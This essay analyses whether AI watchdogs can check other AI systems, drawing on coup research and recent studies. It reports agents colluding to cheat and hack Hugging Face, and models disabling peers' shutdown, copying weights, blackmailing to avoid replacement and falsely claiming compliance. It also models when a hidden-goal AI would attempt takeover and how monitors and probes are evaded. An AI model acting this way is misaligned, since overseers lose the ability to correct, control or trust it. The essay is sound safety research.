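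OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Many got tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test's design. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared internal system, where they set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. This was closer to a cheating ring than a coup, but the agents did break into another company's systems against their instructions.

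Of 533 agents that had already been active on the board for some hours, more than 90 percent quickly joined the attack, though some perhaps only briefly. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to participate, according to a passage from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quoted in a LessWrong comment. The refusal shows that agents built on the same model do not always make the same choice, so the earlier picture of 1,000 copies making one decision is too simple. But the refusal did not protect Hugging Face. To serve as a counterweight, the agent would also have had to warn somebody, and OpenAI had assigned these agents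 to attack software, not to monitor other agents.

OpenAI had other chances to notice. On 4 July, before the main test began, heavy agent traffic caused an outage in the shared system and prompted a security investigation. OpenAI paused several tests and wiped an earlier message board. It resumed them on 7 July, and the agents had new boards by the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

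Besides the number of agents that joined, two other findings show their similarity. At least two agents separately invented the same kind of private mailbox within about five hours. The agents also understood messages so compressed that the investigators thought essential context was missing. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents could do this because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

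Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They had separate scores to protect, but some gave them up for the group. This weakens the hope that AI counterweights will resist, as De Bruin's guards do, because they have something of their own to lose. Training may explain the agents' behavior as well as similarity does, since one researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

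The agents overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to wait and worried about impostors, and by 13 July some had begun signing their messages cryptographically. But these quarrels were about how to carry out the project, and they did not protect Hugging Face.

Having two models from one developer did not prevent the attack. About 95 percent of the attackers came from one internal research model and about 5 percent from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. Sol produced about 10 percent of the transcripts from agents that had contact with the board. If these shares are roughly right, a little under a third of the Sol agents joined the attack, compared with around three fifths of the others. Sol may have been somewhat less prone to join, or its agents may have stopped running earlier or received different tasks.

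Every agent in the incident was OpenAI's, so we cannot learn from it whether having several developers would have helped. A model from another company might have joined, ignored the message board or raised the alarm. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. The tendency to communicate without permission therefore does not seem unique to OpenAI's models, but these reports are not evidence that agents from rival companies would work together.

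### Investigators with the same problem

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the investigation's analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The Sol agent that wrote up the case did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it said the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since other agents on the board had approved it.

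One would expect this from the studies of similar judges, but nobody gave the same transcripts to another developer's model, which might have been just as lenient. The investigators also say they could not rule out deliberate deception by Sol, although they noticed no specific case of it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI limited their inquiry to a short period in July, so they could not establish how the agents came to behave this way.

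A monitor less similar to the agents might have done better. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and the outside investigators did not check it. But they thought the filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. If so, filters built for a narrow purpose would have been more useful than hundreds of capable peer agents.

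### Different goals, and harm that needs many systems

Developers need not accept whatever similarity they happen to get, and can try the two remedies that Clymer and colleagues suggest for collusion.

A developer who could train AI systems precisely enough to give them different goals could probably have given them safe ones. Training for different goals makes more sense as a way to spread risk when developers cannot choose goals precisely. Two systems with different data and different later training may go wrong in different ways, and the developer does not need to know how in advance. But making the systems different may also make them less capable. Goel and colleagues say that making a model less similar to others without reducing its capability is an open problem. Systems that have gone wrong in different ways could also still make the kind of bargain described earlier.

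If AI systems can cause a disaster only by acting together, training does not have to make each one as reliable. Clymer and colleagues divide a deployment into small subsystems, such as one agent and the monitor that checks its output. The developer first has to show that no subsystem is likely to cause a disaster alone, and then that several are unlikely to do so by interacting. A bank could apply this by preventing any AI system from both preparing and approving a large payment, so that one defecting system could not empty an account.

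The Hugging Face incident shows why the second step has to be done carefully. Formally, every agent in the test was a separate subsystem. Wijk and colleagues conclude that together the agents reached several goals that similar agents working alone probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Anyone who had assessed the agents one by one would have underestimated what they could do together.

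How well the bank's rule works also depends on whether the two systems fail independently. If each has a 1 percent chance of approving a fraudulent payment and their failures are independent, one such payment in 10,000 gets through. If both systems run on the same model and the same trick fools both, the rate is closer to one in 100, and the second approval adds almost no protection.

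## Whether an AI counterweight would act, and be believed

An AI system that stays loyal when others defect protects nobody unless it acts. Judging by the research on coups, a human guard is most likely to resist when he would lose something if the plotters won, can tell early that a coup has begun, has the means to block it, and expects a reward if it fails. AI systems might meet some of these conditions more easily than a presidential guard does, and others hardly at all.

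### Loyalty and reward

Developers might train an AI system to report misconduct whatever it stands to gain or lose. Alternatively, the system might act as if it were pursuing a score or some other goal, and report misconduct because doing so serves that goal. Research on guards mostly concerns people who resist coups because they expect to benefit. Most of the officers Singh studied chose the side they expected to win, and the guards De Bruin studied had reason to fight because a new ruler would probably disband them. We can learn little from this research about a system that would report even a plot that was certain to succeed.

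A loyal system would be a better guard than a reward-seeking one, but developers could not easily tell which they had. In ordinary work, developers reward systems for reporting defection, so both kinds would report it. They would behave differently only when the defectors looked likely to win and could offer more than the developers, a situation that is hard to stage convincingly in a test.

It is therefore worth working out what a reward-seeking watchdog would do. Take one that cares only about its next score, between 0 and 1. Its developers give it 0.9 by default and 1 for a correct report. If the defectors win, they control the scores, and they give 0 to a watchdog that reported them and 1 to one that kept quiet. Let q be the chance that they win, whatever this watchdog does. Its choices are then worth

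reporting: 1 − q

silence: 0.9 × (1 − q) + q

Reporting is better only if q is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. Suppose the developers also investigate afterwards, and half the time they discover the watchdog's silence and give it 0. Reporting is then better if q is below about 35 percent. If the watchdog expects the defectors to give it nothing whether or not it reports, reporting is better at any q below 1. This commitment problem leads human guards to resist, and it would help developers too, unless AI systems can make promises to each other that officers cannot.

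Clymer and colleagues suggest similar scoring to discourage collusion by AI advisers that judge whether other systems are safe. But as the example shows, what the defectors could offer matters as much as what the developers offer.

### Copies that fight each other

AI agents do resist each other when their own tasks are at stake. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same Claude model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language. At first they did not know about each other. Over four hours they disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed each other's processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

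These agents shared all their training and still fought, whereas some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident gave up their own scores to help the group. The most likely reason is that each of the fighting agents could succeed only if the others failed. A developer might therefore give a watchdog a reason to resist defection by assigning it a job that the defection would ruin. An AI system responsible for keeping a company's accounts in order would have reason to resist another system that was emptying them, but it might have no reason to resist one that was copying itself to an outside server.

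Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, and 98 percent of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended well, across models, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. That was a good outcome because the conflict came from contradictory instructions, but a truce between a watchdog and a defector would be a disaster.

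### Models that report each other

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested whether agents report a teammate who cheats. The study ran 420 teams, each with three agents from one of seven models, on coding tasks in which one of the five automatic tests contradicted the instructions, so no program that followed the instructions could pass them all. The researchers controlled a fourth teammate, which announced that it had cheated and that everyone does, announced that it had reported the faulty test, or said nothing.

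When the teammate admitted cheating, the two Claude models mentioned this in 87 to 97 percent of their final reports to the user. The other five models did so in 0 to 20 percent, averaging about 6 percent. One of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the message containing the admission, so it could not have reported it.

The agents that reported the cheat were the two Claude models, which never cheated themselves. The other five models cheated in most of their runs. A developer could use this kind of test to choose watchdogs, but in these results every good candidate comes from one company. Choosing the models most willing to report could therefore mean losing the independence that makes several watchdogs better than one.

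The prospect of an audit made little difference to how often agents reported the cheat. Ozer and colleagues told half the teams that a human auditor would review their chat, and 31 percent of those agents reported it, compared with 29 percent of the others. Perhaps the models report out of habits learned in training, regardless of who is watching. But the auditor was checking the chat and not the final reports, so this was a weak test of whether incentives matter.

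The experiment was also very unlike a coup. The cheat confessed without being asked, so nobody had to detect anything. The offence was minor, the agent lost nothing by reporting it, and no powerful group of agents stood to gain if everyone kept quiet.

Watchdogs may also pick up the attitudes of the agents they watch. Among agents that cheated, 13.7 percent described cheating as normal after reading the teammate's confession, compared with 3.4 percent when the teammate said nothing. For DeepSeek's model, the confession raised the rate of cheating from 78 to 98 percent, and the honest message lowered it to 45 percent. So an honest agent might improve the behaviour of others without threatening them. However, in 60 further teams that mixed models from different companies, agents with an honest teammate cheated slightly more often than those with a silent one (65 percent versus 60). That sample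 is too small to show much, but proposals for AI counterweights usually involve mixed teams.

### Models that shield each other

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports a less encouraging finding from a team led by Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who calls the behavior peer preservation. The researchers gave seven models jobs at a fictional company. Each model had to grade another AI agent's work or manage the server that held that agent's weights, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the other agent's shutdown. Nobody asked the models to prevent the shutdown.

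All seven models sometimes protected the other agent by inflating grades, switching off the shutdown mechanism or copying the agent's weights to another server. In 99.7 percent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, refusing the task, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other agent deserved an appeal.

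*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, repeated parts of this with five of the models, running each combination of model, scenario and relationship 50 times. It confirmed that the behaviour exists and that in most scenarios it grows stronger when the two agents have a good history. The rates were less stable, and those for Gemini 3 Flash, the source of the 99.7 percent figure, held up least well. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of their original rates, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20, and the original researchers also got different results when they ran it again.

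The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose his job if the model gave him a low grade. Across four models, the rates of protecting the human and the AI agent did not differ significantly. This suggests that the models were lenient towards any colleague whom an honest grade would harm, rather than siding with AI systems against people.

A watchdog that protects its peers out of leniency can be as bad as one that protects them out of solidarity. But the agents that the models protected had only done poor work, and nobody had caught them stealing passwords or attacking another company. A model might shield a peer that works poorly and still report a dangerous one, as many people would. Researchers could find out only by running the same scenarios with a peer that had plainly defected.

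Developers could also remove some of the conditions that encourage leniency. In these experiments, the model knew the consequences of its verdict and often had a record of past cooperation with the other agent. Developers could withhold the consequences from a watchdog. They could also keep it from building up a history with another agent by moving it between assignments, as some rulers rotate their officers, and wiping its memory of earlier ones.

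Watchdogs that act for reward could also collude without any sympathy for each other. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran, three to eight agents with the same wholesale costs sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Limiting communication, as Drexler recommends, may therefore not prevent collusion when each agent can see what the others do.

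### Noticing and acting in time

Unlike a guard commander facing a possible coup, an AI watchdog can read every command as another system issues it and does not need sleep, but it may still accept claims it should doubt.

Anthropic tested whether a model could detect a lying source by having it make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts, one of whom regularly lied. The reports overlapped enough for the model to catch the lies by comparing them, but it wasn't told that a scout might lie. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the weaker Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent. A watchdog would know to be suspicious, so these figures may understate how well it could do. But a capable defector would probably lie more carefully than a scripted scout.

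One watchdog may notice something the others miss and then fail to convince them. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or investment. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each deciding fact was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17 and 36 percent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

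This is a good reason not to let a panel of watchdogs vote on whether to raise the alarm. If three see nothing and one sees a theft, the vote will hide the most important report. Letting any watchdog alert a person by itself would be safer, as long as people can deal with the extra false alarms.

The watchdog also needs some way to stop the attempt, since military history suggests that it shouldn't rely on reports alone. Palace guards in Saigon and Benin helped because they held off the attackers before other officers decided who was winning. AI systems can act faster than any human evaluator can read, so a watchdog that can only send reports to an evaluator may be too late. The agents that fought over the conversion of a program easily locked each other out, so blocking is technically easy for a system with the right permissions.

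However, every model in that experiment quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, when they were only following different instructions. A watchdog with the power to delete its rivals might make the same mistake and destroy innocent ones. Allowing it only to suspend another system for an hour, with a person deciding what happens next, would avoid the worst of this, but the outcome would then depend entirely on that person's decision.

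### Accusations that people cannot check

A ruler who hears gunfire at the palace gate does not need anyone to verify it, but a warning from an AI watchdog may be hard to check. The watchdog might report that 200 lines in a large piece of software, each harmless by itself, will together let another system escape in March. If people cannot tell whether this is true, they may ignore a real attack or shut down a system that has done nothing wrong.

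Some doubt that AI systems can effectively monitor each other beyond a certain level of capability, even if they don't collude. If AI systems do most of a company's research and security work, faster than its staff can follow, the staff may have no independent way to tell whether anything is wrong. Developers could train a system to announce a conspiracy or to deny one, so neither statement would be evidence of whether one exists. It is also unclear whether a human judge who hears two AI systems argue would reach the truth or just choose the more persuasive answer.

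Rewards can further discourage a watchdog from reporting a real attack. Suppose it gains 1 point for an accusation that people accept and loses 1 for an accusation they reject. It discovers an attack so subtle that people would believe its report only 30 percent of the time. Reporting would earn an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so the watchdog keeps quiet even though it is certain of the attack. If the developers cut the penalty to 0.2, reporting would earn 0.3 − 0.14 = 0.16, and the watchdog would report. But it would then also gain from inventing attacks if people believed more than one in six of them. Watchdogs would therefore concentrate on attacks that people can recognise, which the most capable defectors would avoid.

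If all the AI systems accused each other and people could not tell which was right, an honest informer might go unrewarded. A system with bad aims might anticipate this, and would then have more reason to make a deal with the other AI systems than with humans.

The accused system's own account will not settle whether the accusation is true. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examines what agents wrote in their final reports after breaking rules at work. In 12 of 20 cases, Gemma 4 26B, one of Google's open models, falsely claimed to have complied. The six models with the most violations disclosed them in only 1 to 9 of their 19 or 20 cases, while the other six disclosed them in most of theirs. Other evidence can mislead too, since some of the quarrelling Claude agents disguised their malicious code as someone else's. A dishonest watchdog could plant evidence in the same way.

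### Evidence anyone can test, and payment later

One reply to this pessimism is that an attack can be easy to confirm even when it is hard to find. Someone who could not have found a hidden flaw in a large program can still run the program on an isolated machine and see it send out a password, without understanding how the attack works. Developers could reward an accusation only if it came with a demonstration like that, which would also leave most false accusations unrewarded.

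I think this reply works for theft, break-ins and unauthorised copying, which leave traces that ordinary software can record. It is much less convincing for slow sabotage. If an AI researcher quietly steers a company away from its most promising safety work, there may be nothing to run on an isolated machine. A watchdog could only give its opinion that the decisions were worse than they should have been.

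Developers could at least measure how good their evaluators are. Clymer and colleagues describe tests in which evaluators train one model to misbehave on a few rare inputs and another to behave well, and developers try to tell them apart. Accusations could be tested in a similar way, by mixing accusations about attacks that were actually planted with accusations about invented ones and counting how often the human evaluators judge correctly. This would show roughly where the evaluators stop being useful, though only for attacks that people are able to plant.

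Another reply is to reward reports once time has shown whether they were correct. Clymer and colleagues propose this for AI advisers. Developers would store an adviser's weights and memory, then judge its advice in hindsight and reward it accordingly. If the watchdog in the example above expected a later review to vindicate 80 percent of true reports, reporting its subtle discovery would be worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, even with the full penalty for a rejected report.

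This requires a system that values rewards it will receive much later, not one that cares only about its next score. People must also still be in charge when the reward is due. Defectors could promise later rewards too, so Clymer and colleagues add that developers could destroy the stored weights if human institutions seemed about to lose power. They rate the overall argument for trusting such advisers as weak, because it depends on a correct model of the advisers' motives, but they think parts of it, including the later review, could apply to very capable systems.

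Hindsight is also least useful when the stakes are highest. If people act on a report and no attack follows, they may never learn whether one would have. If they wait for proof, the attack may leave nobody to reward the AI that reported it. A middle course, unavailable to a ruler who suspects a general, is to suspend the accused system and take time to study a saved copy of everything it did.

The people who receive the reports have their own incentives. Clymer and colleagues asked thirty people about a misaligned AI system that threatened to make them suffer later, and five said they would not report it. The sample is small and the question was hypothetical, but a watchdog scheme could fail if people don't pass on its warnings, even if every watchdog does its job.

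The law may not protect those who set up the watchdogs either. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) considers whether the European Union's whistleblower protections cover someone who delegates the task to an AI agent, and who is liable if the agent wrongly sends out private information, but leaves both questions open. It argues that today's systems would be auditors more than whistleblowers, since their makers have not designed them to recognise that their own work might be illegal or unethical.

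### Whether new watchers provoke

Creating a new guard can provoke a coup by angering officers and by giving them a reason to act before the guard is ready. The anger may have no counterpart in AI, because a model has no regimental honour or career for a watchdog to threaten. But developers could impose a similar loss by cutting the model's access or rewards when they introduce the watchdog.

Models sometimes react badly to the prospect of being replaced. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models handling a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut them down. Many threatened to expose the affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of runs. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang treats such blackmail, and the corporate espionage that models also resorted to, as a stage beyond pretending to accept new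 training.

These tests left the models few good options and gave them the means to commit blackmail. In later work that Kahn describes, Google DeepMind traced much of the behaviour to instructions that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without such language, which businesses hardly ever use, the risk of scheming or sabotage fell to almost nothing.

Subtler forms of the bias may persist. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model the same performance figures in two roles, first as the current system, which may be shut down, and then as its proposed replacement. A model shows the bias if it recommends keeping the current system in the first role and replacing it in the second. This happened most when the replacement was less than 2 percent better, so that either answer was easy to defend. The benchmark measures advice, not sabotage, but a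 company that asked its existing AI system whether it needed a watchdog might get a similarly slanted answer.

Song's team found a more direct reason to worry about adding a second system. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 percent of trials when it knew a peer existed, compared with 1 percent when it did not. The peer was a colleague, not a watchdog, and some of the models' reasoning was about surviving for the colleague's sake. A watchdog that shared no history with the worker might have a different effect or none.

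The deadline could matter even for a system that has no resentment. Clymer and colleagues worry about systems that hide bad aims while they wait for a good opportunity. Suppose one of them values a successful takeover at 100, ordinary service at 5 and capture at 0. It has an 8 percent chance of success today but expects a 30 percent chance next year, when its users will have given it more access. It waits because an attempt has an expected value of 8 today and 30 next year.

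Suppose the developers now announce that a watchdog will start work next month, cutting the AI's later chance of success to 2 percent. Waiting is no longer worth much, but an attempt today is still worth 8, more than the 5 the AI gets from ordinary service, so it acts at once. The announcement has provoked an attempt, but one with an 8 percent chance of success instead of the 30 percent the developers would have faced later. They may well prefer that, provided a failed attempt does little damage.

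They could do better by starting the watchdog before announcing it. The system's best attempt would then be worth only 2, and it would keep serving. A ruler can rarely do this, because recruiting and arming a guard takes months and his officers can watch it happen, but a developer can switch on a watchdog between tasks. The watchdog is harder to keep secret if the AI systems already read the company's files, which is how some of the models in Song's experiments learned about their peers.

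## What mutual watching costs AI deployments

A developer can switch on a monitor much faster than a ruler can build a rival security force, but the monitor takes computing power and staff time and reduces performance for as long as it runs. The fourth premise of the argument for AI counterweights is that developers can bear these losses.

### Computing power and delay

The clearest public figure comes from OpenAI, which widened its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the monitored inference compute (the computing power used to run models rather than train them), though this varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that the company did not say what share of its total computing it monitors.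 If the share were a quarter, the overhead would be 5 percent of the total.

A watcher's cost depends mostly on how much it reads. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates a monitor's cost from the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it reads and writes and the price of each. Suppose an agent's task produces 100 messages of 1,000 tokens each. A watcher that reads each message once, without the others, reads 100,000 tokens. A watcher that rereads the whole history for each new message reads about 5 million, or about 20 million if the task is twice as long. But the cheaper watcher will probably miss a theft that the agent spreads over several messages, each harmless by itself.

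Watching also takes time. OpenAI's system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. This does not slow the agents down, but the alert may come too late to stop them. Anthropic has built a classifier for its cybersecurity tests that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs. If each check like this took two seconds, an agent that takes 500 actions would finish about 17 minutes later.

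### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a company's AI agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A watcher catches 90 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It will raise 9 true alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

If checking an alarm takes a person ten minutes, the company needs 21 people working eight hours a day. Each will check 48 alarms a day and see a real one about every two days, so they may well start to assume that alarms are false.

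Anthropic had a similar problem, though with flawed training tasks rather than defecting agents. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was producing simulated training environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to rule on every environment that the automated checks flagged. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

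Adding a second watcher can make the problem worse. If two watchers like the one above make independent mistakes and either can raise the alarm, they catch 99 percent of harmful actions but raise about 2,000 false alarms a day. If the company acts only when both agree, it gets about one false alarm a day but catches only 81 percent of harmful actions. Similar models tend to share mistakes, so they would probably do worse under either rule.

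The false alarms also limit how a company can safely respond to an alarm. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider shutting a system down automatically when a monitor flags it. They conclude that nearly every flag would have to be correct for this to work, and that even a very confident flag should usually lead to an audit instead. In the example, automatic shutdown would stop about 110 harmless actions for every harmful one.

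The company also needs a fallback for when it stops a system. Doing nothing is often safe, but not if the system was steering a car or running a business that needs constant adjustment. A simpler, more trusted system might take over, but Shah and colleagues point out that it may be unable to manage what the more capable one has set up. They suggest regular drills with the replacement, which would require the company to maintain a standby system as well as a watcher.

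OpenAI's new rule is more drastic. For the most serious alarms, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule can work only if such alarms are rare, since a thousand a day would mean one every 86 seconds.

### Cheap checks first

Developers can reduce both compute and human review by checking in stages. Shah and colleagues describe a first check that uses little compute and flags nearly everything harmful, along with a lot that is harmless. Slower, more precise checks then examine what it flagged, and people review only what remains.

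Suppose the company puts a cheap check in front of its watcher, which is expensive to run. The check flags 95 percent of harmful actions and 2 percent of harmless ones, so the watcher reads about 20,000 actions a day instead of 1,000,000. If the check and the watcher miss harmful actions independently, together they catch about 86 percent of them, compared with 90 percent before. False alarms will fall to between 20 and 1,000 a day, depending on how often both wrongly flag the same harmless actions.

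Developers' first check is often an activation probe, a small classifier that adds very little computing because it reads a model's internal activity while the model runs. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that putting a probe in front of a language-model monitor typically matched the monitor's performance with a third to a half of the computing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reviews similar work, including a system that kept most of the language model's performance while using little more computing than the probe alone. OpenAI's new monitoring also starts with such classifiers, which run on every token a model produces.

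The saving makes the watcher that is cheapest to run the most important one, because the stronger watchers never see what it lets through. In the study of high-stakes interactions, one request contained the word "jammer", which suggested danger, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the request as low-stakes. An AI system trying to defect would not need to deceive the best watcher if it could get past the probe.

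Checks that use very little computing power can also send too many actions to the next stage. *GateWatch* (2026) builds probes from about four features of a model's internal activity and three or four logical rules. These probes use 99.98 percent less memory than a fuller probe and lose about one percentage point of accuracy, but their average accuracy across 24 tasks was about 80 percent. A check that wrongly flagged a fifth of harmless actions would send 200,000 of the company's million actions to the next stage. Developers can reduce that number by making the check less sensitive, but it will then miss more harmful actions.

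Sampling is a cruder way to save money. If a watcher reads a random 0.2 percent of an agent's actions, it has a one in 500 chance of reading any particular one. If the agent does something harmful 500 times, the watcher has about a 63 percent chance of reading at least one instance. Sampling can therefore reveal repeated harmful behavior, but it offers almost no protection against a single decisive act such as a coup.

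### Splitting the work

Some proposals also divide the work among several systems and limit what those systems can tell each other, which can reduce the quality of the work.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams of agents on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total computing budget. In some teams, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. In others, they debated as equals, reported to a coordinating agent, or did both. The table gives approximate success rates for five of the tasks.

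| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

On average, teams did about as well as single agents, but the results differed greatly between tasks. Financial analysis divides easily because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. The planning task was harder to divide. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. The messages between agents used up computing that they needed for planning.

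Coordination also added overhead, ranging from 58 percent for agents that worked separately to 515 percent for those that had both a coordinator and direct contact with each other. Kim and colleagues calculate that these systems therefore needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance.

They also report that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work. These figures estimate the extra computing that coordination failures cause. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

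Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. On software repair, eight models each attempted 20 problems, so the gap between one agent and the best team is fewer than two problems out of 160. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real* (2026) argues that researchers should compare any such effect with how much the results vary when they rerun the same team. But coordination failures do occur. The paper cites an analysis of more than 1,600 agent records that attributes 37 percent of failures to breakdowns between agents, more than to any other cause.

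None of these teams included an AI system that only read another's work. Such a monitor doesn't divide the task, so it should avoid most of these losses. The results are more relevant to Drexler's advice to limit communication. The agents that couldn't communicate succeeded 37 percent of the time on average, compared with 47 percent for single agents, and had the worst results on planning, web research and software repair. Separating AI systems to prevent collusion may therefore reduce performance considerably on tasks that are hard to divide.

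### Second-best suppliers and extra access

If a company divides its work among suppliers, some goes to a model that is worse at it. In the same experiments, OpenAI's models completed 46.5 percent of the financial tasks when they worked alone, while Google's and Anthropic's each completed 28 percent. A company that split this work evenly between OpenAI's and Google's models would have completed about 37 percent. But Anthropic's models did best at planning, so a company could lose less by giving each supplier the tasks it does best. These averages cover models from 2025, including small ones, so they illustrate the loss but do not measure today's gap between suppliers.

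The loss is much smaller if the second supplier's model only watches, because the best model still does all the work and a weaker watcher can still be useful.

A watcher has to see what the worker does, so it may see passwords, customer records and unreleased research. If it can also block actions, it is one more system that could defect, a mild form of the guardianship dilemma. Shah and colleagues think the danger is limited if the watcher can only judge another system's output. They worry mainly that it might collude by not reporting bad behaviour.

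To help the worker, such a watcher would have to stay silent reliably, because developers would soon catch the worker if the watcher reported even half of the harmful actions. Developers can therefore test watchers on staged attacks that closely resemble real work. They can also paraphrase the worker's output and remove details that seem irrelevant before the watcher reads it, which makes secret signals harder to send and reduces what the watcher learns. But one of those details might have exposed an attack.

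Using a rival's model as the watcher also puts trade secrets at risk. A developer that asked a competitor's system to monitor its unreleased models would reveal its research to that competitor, unless the developer could run the system on its own computers. An ordinary company would have to trust two suppliers with its secrets instead of one.

### What developers and governments do now

The developers that have published details mostly use their own models to monitor each other. In March 2026 an OpenAI researcher announced in *How we monitor internal coding agents* that the company monitored 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. A reader objected that a scheming model might not report itself. The researcher shared this concern but thought it best on balance to rely mainly on the strongest models, and said that OpenAI also checked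 each record with other monitors, including older models. Older models add some variety, but they come from the same developer and probably share much of their training with the newer ones.

IT Brief UK reports that in five months that system reviewed tens of millions of agent records and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own tests, and no alerts of the highest severity. About seven alerts a day is manageable, but the count doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed.

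The 99.9 percent figure also covered only coding agents. After the Hugging Face attack that July, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not been monitoring all the training and other runs in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more capable Astra model, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

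Anthropic's coverage was more uneven. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarises the company's 186-page report of that name. Two monitors, both Claude models, checked internal traffic after the fact:

| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Reasoning from common agent set-ups | All |
| Important tool use by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other reasoning that involves tools | 5% |
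| Other traffic that involves tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

After further filtering, about 50 records a week reached human reviewers. In one case outside the monitoring, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to check. At the end of August, the company said it had extended monitoring after the fact to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents.

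Governments buy AI from several suppliers. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Federal purchasing guidance from the same year tells agencies to avoid depending on one vendor, mainly to preserve competition. An agency could follow that guidance without ever having one supplier's system check another's.

### Which costs armies share

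Splitting work causes losses in armies and AI systems for much the same reason. Military units that cannot talk freely coordinate badly in battle, and AI agents that must condense what they know into short messages lose information that a single agent would have kept. Guards also compete with the army for money and equipment, as watchers compete with other AI systems for computing power.

A good soldier assigned to the guard is unavailable to the army, but a developer can run another copy of a capable model without taking it away from any other job. Moving skilled people to security does take them away from other work. In 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing most new product features while it did so.

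False alarms are a much larger problem for AI watchdogs than for palace guards, who don't have to judge a million actions a day and can usually tell when a coup is under way.

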